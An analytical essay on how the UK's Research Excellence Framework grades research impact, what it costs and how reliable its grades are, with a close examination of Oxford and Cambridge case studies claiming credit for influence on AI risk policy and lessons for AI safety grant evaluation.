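| Share of the overall result | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| When the research appeared | 1993 to 2013 | 2000 to 2020 | 2008 to 2028 |
| When the impact happened | January 2008 to July 2013 | August 2013 to December 2020, including a Covid extension | August 2020 to July 2028 |
| Minimum quality of the research | two stars | two stars | none |
| Fewest case studies per submission | two | two | one |
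| Maximum length | four pages | five pages | 2,200 words |

The number of case studies a department must submit depends on how many research staff it has. Under the REF 2029 impact guidance (2025), a department with fewer than ten full-time staff submits one or two, a department with 20 to 40 submits three, and a department with 170 submits eight. Each missing case study gets the lowest grade, and a department may not submit extras.

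The guidance suggests 100 words to summarise the impact, 600 to describe the research and 1,500 to explain how the research led to the impact and who benefited. The university can add up to six references to the research and up to ten outside sources that could confirm its claims. Oxford and Cambridge had to fit their case studies on AI risk into a template of this kind.

The date windows allow a gap of more than 20 years between research and impact, since a paper from January 2008 can support an impact from July 2028. Universities may also resubmit an old case study if its effects have continued, and *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the final rules no longer require them to flag it as a repeat. But panels ignore any effect that has not happened yet. Preventing harm counts as impact, so a department could take credit for a risk that its work has already reduced.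 To get credit for work that might avert an AI disaster in 2035, the department would have to point to something that changed before August 2028, such as a law or a company's testing policy.

### The test of whether research made a difference

A case study is eligible only if the research made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact. REF 2029 defines this to mean that without the research, the impact would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. A panel that finds the contribution too slight must leave the case study unclassified.

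This condition is stricter than the one most of the medical charities applied, but a case study either passes or fails it. If it passes, the panel grades the impact itself, and no rule reduces the grade in proportion to the department's share of the credit. Several universities can submit the same impact, and each can receive four stars for it. A funder that used these rules would count shared successes several times.

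The test also applies to the research rather than to the grant that funded it. A university must report any outside funder, the grant number and the amount, but panels do not normally see this information. They do not consider whether the team could have done the same work without a particular grant, or how much the work cost, so a £50,000 project and a £50 million centre receive the same grade for the same effect. The REF collects the funding details partly so that funders can search the published database for case studies that name their grants, but a funder would have to work out value for money itself.

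In 2014 and 2021 the research also had to be good enough to earn at least two stars, which meant quality "recognised internationally". The funding bodies have removed that condition for 2029 because they judged that it was burdensome and excluded valuable local work. Cross, in *Clear and collaborative REF 2029*, also hopes the change will help institutions of all sizes show locally rooted impact. As a result, mediocre research with a large effect can now earn the top grade for impact. A funder that wants to know whether a grantee's work was good would have to grade that separately.

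### From reach and significance to stars

Each of the 34 subject areas has a sub-panel, which works under one of four main panels: medicine and life sciences, physical sciences and engineering, social sciences, or arts and humanities. Most members are academics. People who use research in their jobs, for example in government, charities or companies, join them to assess impact. REF 2021 asked that the members of each sub-panel together command the respect of both researchers and the wider communities concerned.

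Panels use two criteria, reach and significance. Reach is how widely the effect spread, and significance is how much it changed things for those affected. The definitions of the grades in REF 2021's *Annex A* are short:

| Grade | Reach and significance of the impact |
|---|---|
| Four stars | Outstanding |
| Three stars | Very considerable |
| Two stars | Considerable |
| One star | Recognised but modest |
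| Unclassified | Little or none, or the case study was not eligible |

Panel members form a single view of reach and significance together rather than scoring each separately and adding the scores. Reach is not measured by distance, so an impact confined to one region of the UK can earn four stars, and one that crosses borders may earn fewer than two. A small but deep effect, such as one that reaches most of the people with a rare disease, can therefore score well.

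The definitions do not specify where "very considerable" ends and "outstanding" begins, so panels work this out by discussing cases. In a 2010 trial run, according to the report published by REF 2014, some members of a medical research panel thought that only an internationally applicable benefit deserved the top grade, and others disagreed. Some expected preventive medicine to be hard to assess, because success means that an illness does not occur. The panel also thought that when many groups had contributed to an impact, a department in such a "crowded field" would need a unique or outstanding role to score highly.

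AI safety has both of those difficulties. Much of its work is preventive, and a new company policy on dangerous models may draw on papers from a dozen groups. Under the pilot panel's approach, each of those groups would get a lower grade. This avoids some double counting, but it could mean that no group gets a high grade for a success they achieved together.

For 2029, all four main panels have agreed on common definitions of quality for the first time. REF 2029 says this change makes the language consistent and does not alter the standard for each star rating.

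### How ratings become money

The REF publishes the percentage of each submission's case studies at each level, but not the grades of individual case studies. A department with three case studies, rated four, three and two stars, gets an impact profile of one third at each level. In 2029 that profile will make up 25 per cent of the department's overall result. Research publications will make up 55 per cent, and statements about strategy and the research environment 20 per cent.

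Each part of the UK has its own funding formula. In England, four-star work carries four times the weight of three-star work, and work below three stars earns nothing. The department in the example therefore has an average weight of (4 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 1.67, for impact. The formula multiplies this by the number of staff and by a factor for the cost of the subject. If the panel had given the three-star case study four stars, the average would have been 2.67, and the department's impact money would have been 60 per cent higher.

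The value of a case study also depends on the size of the department. Under the 2029 rules, a department with 18 staff submits two case studies, so each determines the impact money for nine people. A department with 168 staff submits seven, so each determines the money for 24. Fast Track Impact calculated the values for 2023–24 and found this link with size, as well as large differences between panels. Within a panel, however, a four-star publication was worth about the same to any university.

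So most of the money depends on the line between three and four stars, which the official definitions distinguish only by the adjective each uses. A foundation that only wanted to learn from its grants would have no reason to copy these weights. If it used the grades to decide on renewals, it would create the same pressure at the line between renewal and rejection.

### What the exercise costs

The 2021 REF cost about £471 million, according to an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis summarised in UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*. The funding bodies spent £17 million running it, panel members' time was worth £24 million, and preparing submissions cost universities the remaining £430 million.

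Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023) puts the cost of the previous REF, in 2014, at £246 million. It puts the cost of the 2008 exercise, which preceded the REF and did not cover impact, at £66 million. UKRI reports a smaller increase in universities' costs, of around 50 per cent since 2014, and warns that a change of method makes the two rounds hard to compare. Much of the increase came from the rise in the number of researchers covered, from 52,000 to 76,000.

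Impact accounted for £141 million of the 2021 spending, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities spent average £3 million each 2021 REF*. That is about £21,000 per case study. Times Higher Education's *REF 2014* reports that the median case study in 2014 cost £7,500 and took about 30 days. In a pilot before the first REF, when no money depended on the result, a case study took five days. Catriona Manville of RAND Europe, who led an evaluation of the process, suspected "gold plating", and many universities admitted to rewriting case studies more than ten times.

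Five days is close to the five or six that Kalucy's Australian team needed for the analysis in a Payback case study. The other 25 days probably went mostly on making the case look as strong as possible, which would have taught people little about what the research had done. A foundation could avoid much of this waste by writing the case studies itself or capping the time grantees spend on them.

UKRI puts the REF's cost at 3 to 4 per cent of the funding it guides, compared with around 12 per cent for competitions in which researchers apply for project grants. On Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025, the same share would be $12 million to $16 million a year, enough to pay for a large evaluation team. But £21,000 is several times the size of a typical BlueDot Impact grant, so a funder of small grants could assess only a few of them this way.

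### Do the panels' grades mean much?

The funding bodies asked RAND Europe to examine whether the first round of impact grading had been reliable, robust and fair. RAND published the results in *Assessing impact submissions for REF2014* (Manville, Guthrie and colleagues, 2015) and announced them enthusiastically in *It Worked* (2015). The academics and research users on the panels thought the process had been fair. RAND also identified problems to solve before the next round, including differences in how panels worked and the risk that universities would make false or unsupported claims.

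Panel members are in a good position to notice chaos or bias in their meetings. Their approval is much weaker evidence that the grades were right, because they were judging their own work. Giving the same case studies to two panels that did not confer, and comparing their grades, would test reliability directly.

Another weakness is that the published grades bunch at the top. In 2014, about 44 per cent of impact received four stars and another 40 per cent received three. In 2021, the shares were about 50 and 37 per cent. If a funder graded 50 grants with the 2021 distribution, about 25 would share the top grade. That may be tolerable for dividing money among whole universities, but a hits-based funder would lose even more information than it would with the heart and stroke panel's 0 to 9 scale.

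Universities submit only their strongest cases, so even a demanding panel would give high grades. Generous marking would also raise grades, and readers cannot tell from the published figures how much selection and generous marking each contributed.

How panel members came to agree is better documented. *The Evaluation Scale* draws on interviews with evaluators before the 2014 assessment began. Their views ranged widely, from judging an impact largely by the quality of the research behind it to caring mainly about its effect on society. The panels still had to produce one grade for each case study, which they did through discussion.

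Watermeyer (2020) interviewed panel members afterwards. They said that practice rounds and repeated discussion had given them confidence in their scores. The main panels also reviewed sub-panels' provisional scores, and some members felt this was a kind of surveillance. Watermeyer suggests that scores may have depended less on the merits of the case study as a result. In Kelly's *Higher Education Reform*, a member of the education panel describes the checking within and between panels more favourably, as frequent, thorough and necessary.

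Both accounts can be true, since discussion can correct mistakes and also make people conform. To find out how much of the final agreement came from discussion, a funder can have each panel member record a score before the meeting, as the heart and stroke panel did.

### Panels grade the text

Panel members in 2014 rarely looked at the evidence behind a case study. One member quoted in Wonkhe's *REF impact a new mode of scholarly distinction* recalled being told to leave the evidence alone unless there was a problem, and added, "So really we ignored it". The 2029 guidance makes this practice official. Panels will not follow web links for more information, and outside sources will be used only for audits, which cover a proportion of case studies and any that a panel queries.

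With nearly 7,000 case studies and up to ten sources for each, panels could face almost 70,000 documents if they checked every source. Universities also risk embarrassment if an audit exposes a false claim. But an audit only shows whether the sources support what the university wrote. A case study could pass even if it left out three other teams who persuaded the same minister, unless someone on the panel happened to know about them.

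Panels read little besides the case studies, so the quality of the writing could matter a good deal. Bournemouth University's *New study published comparing high scoring and low scoring impact case studies* (2020) describes a study of texts from the 2014 round that found differences in both language and content in the sections on the research, the impact and the evidence. High-scoring case studies contained fewer of the expressions of uncertainty common in academic writing.

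This does not prove that panels reward style, because better impact could produce both the confident prose and the high score. A department whose research changed a law can name the law, the date and the clause, while one with a weak case has to write that its findings "may have informed" a debate. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write up the same impacts in a confident and a cautious version and send them to different readers.

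Universities can change how they write case studies without waiting for that experiment. The comparison was partly meant to help case study writers choose content and language that communicate their impact, and a university with money at stake will cut the caveats. Losing those caveats would hurt an AI safety funder more than the REF, because influence on laboratories and governments is often uncertain, and a grantee who says so gives the funder useful information. If a funder's own staff write up every grant in the same format and state how confident they are in each claim, differences in salesmanship will matter less.

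### Why the grades say nothing about the average project

Under REF 2029 guidance, universities "should select the strongest examples of impact" and do not have to represent the spread of research in the department. In 2021 there was one case study for every 11 researchers, and each case study could draw on 20 years of work. Projects that changed nothing outside academia do not appear in the results.

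Suppose a department has completed 40 projects, each with a one-in-ten chance of outstanding impact, and must submit three case studies. There is a 78 per cent chance that at least three of its projects are outstanding. If the panel recognises them, the department gets a perfect impact profile, even though about nine in ten of its projects had no outstanding impact. If each project's chance were only one in twenty, the department would still have enough outstanding projects for a perfect profile about a third of the time.

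The size of the department also matters. Departments with 20 and 39 staff both submit three case studies, but the larger one has almost twice as many people to choose from. According to Kelly, some departments included fewer staff in 2014, when universities could decide whom to include, to avoid needing another case study. This will be harder in 2029, when the count will come from national staff records.

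Letting departments select their case studies is defensible for the REF's purposes. Most research has little effect outside academia in any given period, and requiring a case study of every project nationally would cost far more. The funding bodies also want departments to attempt things that may fail, and under selection those failures don't lower a department's impact score. A hits-based funder might accept that reasoning when it assesses an organisation it has given general support.

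An AI safety funder could not conclude much about whether it chooses better than a rival by comparing each funder's two best grants, since the rival may have made five times as many. Unlike the REF panels, the funder has a complete list of what it paid for and can take its cases from that list.

### Scoring individual grants in Australia

In *Does health intervention research have real world policy and practice impacts*, Cohen, Schroeder and colleagues (2015) assessed studies that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded between 2003 and 2007. Each tested an intervention, meaning a treatment or programme intended to improve health. The team wrote a case study for each of 50 grants, and an expert panel scored the case studies much as a REF panel would. This is the nearest precedent for how an AI safety funder might grade its grants.

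The lead researcher on each grant completed two surveys and an interview. The team then searched documents for confirmation, combined everything into a case study and gave the panel a summary. For each reported impact, the panel considered four things:

- *corroboration*, or whether anything besides the researcher's word supported the claim
- *attribution*, or how far the impact came from this particular study
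- *reach*
- *importance*, which corresponds roughly to the REF's significance

Nineteen of the 50 grants, or 38 per cent, had affected policy or practice. High, medium and low scores were about equally common among the 19, so about six grants, or one in eight of the 50, scored high. In the 2021 REF, half of all case studies received the top grade. The two scales differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap is probably because the 50 grants include those that changed nothing, which the REF case studies leave out.

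The figure of 38 per cent may be too high for the whole programme, because the 50 grants were those whose leaders had completed both surveys and the interview, and leaders whose studies had no impact have less reason to take part. The sample is also small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 52 per cent. Studies of treatments and health programmes are closer to practice than most research, so an AI safety funder that supports theoretical work should expect a lower proportion.

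The scoring of corroboration and attribution is the more useful part for a funder. In the REF, auditors check corroboration and attribution only has to meet a threshold, so a high grade can hide weakness in either. The Australian panel had to consider both openly. Documents could not always confirm what researchers had said in interviews, and Cohen and colleagues recommend also asking the people who used the research, and leaving enough time after a study ends before assessing its impact.

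An AI safety funder could copy most of this. It would draw a random sample of its grants, have its staff write two pages on each, and ask a few outsiders to score each grant on the four criteria before they meet. It would need to add an estimate of what would have happened without the money, and a way to record harm.

An AI safety funder would have trouble finding suitable outside assessors, because many of the people who understand a grant well enough to score it have worked with the grantee or depend on the same funders. By contrast, a REF panel on chemistry can recruit from dozens of departments and stop members from assessing their own university's work.

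### Language models as scorers

A funder could score every grant for almost nothing if a language model could grade case studies as a panel would. Kousha and Thelwall (2024), in *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT*, tried this on 6,220 public case studies from the 2021 REF. They prompted GPT-4o mini, a small model, with the official grading guidelines and various parts of each case study. The REF does not publish grades for individual case studies, so they compared the model's scores with the average for the department.

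The correlation was positive in all 34 subject areas, ranging from 0.18 in economics to 0.56 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Even a perfect scorer would have fallen short of 1, because a department's average hides differences among its case studies. The model did best when the researchers changed the guidelines to make it mark more strictly.

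The model also did best when it was given only the title and summary, without the detailed account of the impact. That suggests its grades depended more on what kind of impact a department claimed, and how impressive it sounded, than on how well the evidence supported the claim. A change in national law sounds like a four-star impact whether or not the research had much to do with it. If funders graded grants this way, grantees would soon learn to use language models to write summaries that scored well.

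The model that Kousha and Thelwall tested is far weaker than those available in late 2026, which can search for evidence as well as read a summary. A funder could ask a current model to check whether a regulator's document cites a grantee's paper, who else it cites, and whether the relevant passage appeared in drafts from before the paper came out. REF panels skip these checks for lack of time, and doing them seems a better use of the technology than imitating the panels' grades. In 2029 the REF will allow AI only in internal administration, and Roberts reports that human judgement will still decide quality. Replacing the panels would save little money, because their time accounted for only about 5 per cent of the cost in 2021. Most of the rest was the universities' work on their submissions.

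Funders could also use language models earlier, to score applications. A September 2026 study of language models as grant reviewers covered 2,267 applications and found that agreement between the human reviewers was only 0.24. Those reviewers were assessing applications for funding rather than grading the impact of finished research, but low agreement limits what a comparison with human scores can show in both cases.

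Suppose the 0.24 is a correlation between two reviewers' scores. A model that perfectly predicted the average score of a very large panel would still correlate at only about 0.49 with any one reviewer, because so much of each reviewer's score is individual taste or error. The standard formula for averaging independent scores implies that a panel of three would have a reliability of about 0.49, and that a funder would need 13 reviewers to reach 0.8, which is more than most foundations use.

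When a model and a reviewer disagree, a funder therefore can't tell from their scores alone whether the model is better or worse than the reviewer. To find out, the funder would have to keep the scores that models and people gave each application, fund some of the applications they disagreed on, and see years later which grants had worked.

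## Two universities' case studies on AI risk

In REF 2021, universities submitted at least three case studies about AI risk, all under philosophy. Anyone can read them in full and compare their claims with the supporting documents, which panel members rarely had time to do.

The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* describes the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy* describes the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up in 2012. A second Cambridge case study, *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, describes the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016 with £10 million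 from the Leverhulme Trust. The universities claimed effects that AI safety grants often aim for, such as a new advisory body or a company's decision to hold back a model.

### What Oxford claimed

| What changed, according to Oxford | Work credited | Evidence offered | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public understood AI risk better | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) | Sales, video views, endorsements, readers' posts | Conceptual |
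| A House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI | Testimony by Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI | The committee's report | Instrumental, as far as a recommendation |
| A House of Lords committee recommended more AI doctoral places, and that applicants for research money show awareness of misuse | Testimony by Bostrom, written evidence from FHI | The committee's report | Possibly instrumental |
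| A parliamentary group on AI recommended more attention to other countries | A remark by Allan Dafoe of FHI | The group's report | Conceptual or symbolic |
| Companies and public bodies developed policies on safe AI | Talks, a paper with Google DeepMind, a report led by OpenAI | Lists of talks, a press release, a statement by OpenAI | Instrumental for OpenAI, otherwise not shown |
| The funder Open Philanthropy took up AI safety | *Superintelligence* and earlier work by Bostrom | Two of the funder's web pages and an email | Conceptual, then instrumental |

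Oxford says *Superintelligence* reached more than 7 million people. The book had sold over 250,000 copies, and Bostrom's TED talk had over 4.8 million views on TED's site and over 2.2 million on YouTube. The talk's views alone add up to over 7 million, so Oxford's figure appears to be the number of views of one talk rather than the number of people reached.

Oxford collected public comments from readers to support its claim that the book changed minds. These are good evidence of conceptual use by the people who wrote them, but not of how many others changed their minds. One reader wanted to change fields and work on the problem of controlling AI. An AI safety funder would value such a move more than a million video views, and could have asked the reader a few years later whether they had made it.

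A changed belief counts as impact whether or not the belief is right. Ben Garfinkel is one of the eight researchers on Oxford's staff list. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he argues that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given that they had influenced how millions of dollars were spent. He still supported expanding the field. But if the critics of those arguments are right, some of the attention that Oxford counts as a success went to the wrong problems, and a measure of reach would not show it.

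The claims about companies and public bodies are the weakest. Oxford claims that FHI contributed to policies at the Bank of England and the G30, a group of senior financiers and economists, and as evidence lists a seminar and a talk that Bostrom gave there. The evidence for the DeepMind claim is a press release on FHI's own website, in which a co-author calls the collaboration a pleasure and expects more of it.

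OpenAI said it would adopt several recommendations from an April 2020 report on how AI developers can back up their claims about safety, but OpenAI had itself led that report. Oxford describes Miles Brundage as leading FHI's contributors, although the university's own staff table shows that Brundage left in August 2018, and by 2020 Brundage worked for OpenAI. Other FHI researchers also contributed, so Oxford may deserve some credit, but part of this impact is OpenAI accepting recommendations from its own staff.

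### Who persuaded the committees?

Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), not on 24 March as Oxford wrote. That October, the committee recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute to set principles for the technology and advise on regulation.

The committee did quote Cotton-Barratt, mainly on Britain's strong position in this research. For the idea of a commission, it cited joint written evidence from FHI, CSER and two other organisations. It added that Future Advocacy had made the same point and that the innovation foundation Nesta wanted a similar body. At the hearing, Nick Jennings, representing the Royal Society, had also praised the 1980s commission on fertility treatment as a model. FHI probably helped, but the committee could have reached the same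 recommendation without it.

The Leverhulme Centre also claims credit for this recommendation. The University of Cambridge writes that the committee agreed with a suggestion by Price, the centre's academic director, and cites a paragraph number as proof. That paragraph mentions FHI and CSER, the latter of which Price had co-founded, but not Price or the Leverhulme Centre. The Leverhulme Centre was so new that Cotton-Barratt could only tell the committee which universities would probably take part in it. The Oxford Martin School (2016), a separate part of Oxford, also announced that its researchers had contributed evidence to the report.

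The government never set up the commission. Instead it created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was to join two other new bodies in overseeing its work on AI, according to Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018). Oxford's claim therefore ends with advice that ministers did not follow as written, although the new centre did some of what the committee wanted.

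All three case studies also cite the Lords committee's AI inquiry of 2017–18. Oxford cites Bostrom's testimony, CSER cites a footnote to a report it co-wrote, and the Leverhulme Centre cites its written evidence. Oxford takes credit for two recommendations. One was for more money for doctoral places in AI, which almost any university with AI researchers would have wanted. The other, about awareness of misuse, is much closer to FHI's work. For both, Oxford shows only that the recommendation came after the testimony.

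Oxford lists six publications as underpinning research, but none of its claims about Parliament refers to any of them. Committees often call experts for their general knowledge, and those experts can have real influence. However, a funder that paid for a particular paper could not tell from this evidence whether the paper influenced Parliament.

### The $114.8 million

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had committed $114,813,767 to work on AI risk since 2015, and Oxford counts this money as an impact. It cites three documents as evidence: a 2015 report in which the funder recommended *Superintelligence*; a 2016 post by the funder's head, Holden Karnofsky; and a 14 October 2020 email from a programme officer. The officer called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner" and wrote that Bostrom's work had fed directly into the funder's decisions.

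Oxford's text does not mention that Open Philanthropy was also funding FHI. Open Philanthropy lists five grants to the institute from September 2016 to May 2020, with final amounts totalling about $16.9 million. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes the largest, a July 2018 offer of up to £13.4 million over three years, partly for FHI's programme on AI governance. Open Philanthropy had committed $12.3 million of this by January 2021 and made the rest conditional on successful hiring.

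So the award was in its third year when the officer wrote the email in October 2020. It was large for the institute, whose yearly income had been around £1 million in early 2017. The funder had added $1.6 million for a scholars' programme and $0.9 million for doctoral students in 2020, and it revised the doctoral amount that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*.

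An officer who praises a grantee is also defending the funder's choice, so "invaluable" should carry less weight. But Open Philanthropy had no money to gain from FHI, and nobody is better placed to know what changed its mind. It had also publicly acknowledged the influence before it paid out most of the money. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) describes first encountering the worry about advanced AI in 2007 and assuming that experts had good reasons to dismiss it. Karnofsky changed position after getting to know AI researchers, seeing "how *Superintelligence* was received", hearing about a conference in Puerto Rico and learning from other sources.

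That is evidence of a contribution, but not of any particular share of the $114.8 million. Karnofsky's wording also suggests that the experts' response to the book influenced him, rather than its arguments. He had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise were worried, and the book's reception helped to answer that. This is an unusual kind of conceptual use, because he learned from other readers.

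Some of the evidence concerns research that Oxford did not submit. The officer named Bostrom's work on "astronomical waste", the argument that delaying or losing humanity's long-run future would be an enormous loss. Bostrom published that paper in 2003, but Oxford dates the underpinning research from 2013, and the paper is not among the six references.

The total is also partly circular. Open Philanthropy filed one of its grants to FHI, for $1,995,425, under AI risk, so the $114.8 million probably includes it. If so, 1.7 per cent of the impact that Oxford claims for FHI is FHI's own income. This hardly changes the figure, but a funder that graded its FHI grants this way would be counting its own spending as a result of those grants.

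Those grants also could not have produced *Superintelligence*, which came out two years before the first of them. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives the views of Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant and considered the book FHI's most significant output. The funder thought much of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom, whose research already had funding and who gave junior staff little guidance. It warned that extra money might therefore achieve much less than the institute's record suggested. Unlike a panel grading the research, a funder deciding on a renewal needs to consider what extra money would achieve.

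### What CSER claimed

| What changed, according to Cambridge | Work credited | Evidence offered | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New organisations on catastrophic risk shaped their work with CSER's advice | CSER's research in general | Testimonials from two organisations, reports for a third | Conceptual |
| An all-party parliamentary group for future generations came into being | A 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* | Testimonial from the group's coordinator | Instrumental |
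| Lord Bird launched a campaign and a draft Future Generations Bill | The same paper, and advice on drafting | Testimonial from Bird | Instrumental |
| The European Commission revised its thinking on AI regulation | Two written submissions and discussions | A copy of CSER's advice | Not shown |
| The Finnish government commissioned a report on existential risk | CSER's work in general | Testimonial from a professor in Finland | Instrumental |
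| The Pope addressed climate change in an encyclical | A Vatican workshop and report | The encyclical | Conceptual |
| OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results | The *Malicious Use* report (2018) | Testimonial from the Partnership on AI | Instrumental, if the link is real |

Cambridge claims "a significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper on AI, and its evidence is the advice CSER sent. The advice shows that CSER tried to influence the white paper, but showing that it succeeded would require comparing drafts from before and after the advice arrived, or asking the officials who wrote them.

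The parliamentary group is a much stronger case, because its coordinator testified that it "would not exist" without CSER's research. Like other all-party groups, it is an informal gathering of MPs and peers with no power to make law. The 2018 paper had recommended creating this group, and CSER researchers then set it up with sympathetic politicians and hosted its secretariat for a year. It is hard to believe the group would have appeared in that form without the researchers.

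Cambridge's six references do not include the paper behind it. Natalie Jones, one of the paper's authors, was a doctoral student and CSER affiliate when it came out and joined the staff in October 2019. The listed reference on duties to future generations is a 2019 ethics paper by Simon Beard, and Lord Bird had already joined the group as co-chair that February. The more direct cause seems to have been a student's policy proposal and colleagues willing to organise meetings. A funder could conclude that cheap applied work mattered more than a philosophy paper, but the REF template encourages universities to put the academic work first.

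The testimony is also limited in scope. The group held five events on technological risk, started an inquiry into long-term policymaking and briefed civil servants. The coordinator knows how the group began but has no special knowledge of whether its dozens of politicians would have taken up these issues without it.

According to the University of Cambridge, Bird confirmed that without CSER the campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist. Bird is well placed to know this, and CSER did advise on the drafting. But Wales had passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, so a politician with Bird's interests had another model available. People usually find it much harder to say what they would have done without help than to remember who helped them. A funder could learn more by asking when Bird first considered legislation and what other advice was available.

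### The *Malicious Use* report and OpenAI's delay

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI. It grew out of a 2017 workshop that FHI and CSER organised, and it has 26 authors. Among other things, it suggested that researchers might sometimes need to assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Oxford and Cambridge both list it as underpinning research.

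Cambridge credits a recommendation from its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with changing OpenAI's behaviour. The university writes that in early 2019 OpenAI delayed publication of some results "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The results concerned GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model.

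OpenAI did delay publishing the full GPT-2 model, but only until November 2019, nine months after the announcement. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version released was 8 per cent of the full size, and in May OpenAI switched to releasing larger versions in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that in August the company was still considering whether misuse or findings by outside research partners should change its plan to publish the largest version.

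OpenAI's reasoning closely matches the report's, and others noticed the connection straight away, so Cambridge did not invent it afterwards. The day after the announcement, the AI teaching organisation fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which quoted one of the report's recommendations and then argued for releasing the model.

But OpenAI was one of the organisations behind the report. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked there when they signed it, and Brundage, its lead author, joined the company later in 2018. All three then helped write the GPT-2 announcement. Calling the advice "the CSER recommendation" leaves out these three people, who both gave the advice and acted on it.

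The workshop and the report may have developed these people's views and given them a published argument to use with colleagues. Or these people may already have thought that some models were too dangerous to publish, and written this into the report before acting on it at work. OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 had also said that safety and security concerns would reduce what the company published. Only people inside OpenAI could say how much the report influenced the company, but Cambridge's witness came from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition with which CSER later wrote guidance about publication.

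Some critics doubted that misuse was the main reason. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reports that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, called the decision a publicity stunt. If he was right, OpenAI's appeal to the dangers of misuse was symbolic rather than instrumental. But OpenAI released the models in stages over the following months while outside researchers studied them, which makes that reading less likely.

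Cambridge also claims that the decision started a widespread debate, with "consequent behaviour change" across the field. The debate is easy to confirm, and it included The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to release the model. There is less evidence of changed behaviour, and many people in the debate thought OpenAI had made the wrong choice. *Existential risk*, a public web page from the University of Cambridge, turns this into a claim that CSER changed "international norms" and gives no evidence for it.

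### Adding up the credit

Two case studies can list the same report without counting the same effect twice. Oxford ties no specific effect to *Malicious Use*, so only Cambridge claims credit for the GPT-2 delay. The Commons recommendation is the clearest case of double counting, because it appears in both Oxford's case study and the Leverhulme Centre's. REF rules allow such overlaps, but a philanthropic funder has to be more careful because it may support several of the claimants. Suppose a funder values the GPT-2 delay at 100 points and has backed both Oxford's and Cambridge's work on *Malicious Use*. If it gives each grant full credit, its records will show 200 points, or 300 if it also funded OpenAI's safety staff.

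Dividing the points by author avoids this. Four of the 26 authors appear in CSER's staff table and four in Oxford's, which gives each university about 15 points. But Dafoe and Garfinkel joined Oxford after the report came out, according to the university's own dates, and without them Oxford's share is about 8 points. The split also depends on how generously the lead authors added names, and it ignores everyone at OpenAI who took part in the decision but didn't help write the report.

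A counterfactual calculation gives different totals again. If the report needed both universities, removing either would have lost all 100 points, so each gets 100 and the sum is 200. If either could have produced it alone, removing one would have lost nothing, so each gets zero, although together they achieved 100. In both cases, each university's score is correct for a funder deciding whether to make that grant when it knows the other will go ahead, and is misleading only when added to the other university's score.

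The Shapley value, a rule from game theory named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides credit into shares that always add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. If both universities are necessary, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each averages 50. If either would be enough, the first adds 100 and the second nothing, so each again gets 50. The drawback is that the assessor must estimate what every combination of participants would have achieved. Even OpenAI and the two universities form seven combinations, and nobody has good evidence about most of them.

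When several grants contributed to one success, a funder could record the success once, list the grants, and estimate separately what each one added. The funder would then have a reasonable total for its whole portfolio without claiming to know each grant's exact share.

### Witnesses with a connection

The three case studies rely heavily on testimonials, and nearly every witness had worked with the centre in question.

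| Witness | Testified for | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Programme officer, Open Philanthropy | FHI | Its employer funded FHI |
| President, Future of Life Institute | CSER | Tallinn co-founded both organisations |
| Lord Browne, Nuclear Threat Initiative | CSER | Joint project; has also been a visiting researcher at CSER |
| Coordinator, all-party group for future generations | CSER | CSER had hosted the group's secretariat |
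| Lord Bird | CSER | Co-chaired that group |
| Programme lead, Partnership on AI | CSER | Joint work on publication guidance |
| Chief executive, Nuffield Foundation | Leverhulme Centre | Paid for the research it praised |
| Deputy director, UK digital ministry | Leverhulme Centre | Consulted the centre |

Some of these organisations also funded one another. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, had given money to FHI, and Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $250,000. In a field this small, ten supportive letters may be much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. The testimonials could still be accurate, and people who have never worked with a research centre seldom know whether it influenced anything.

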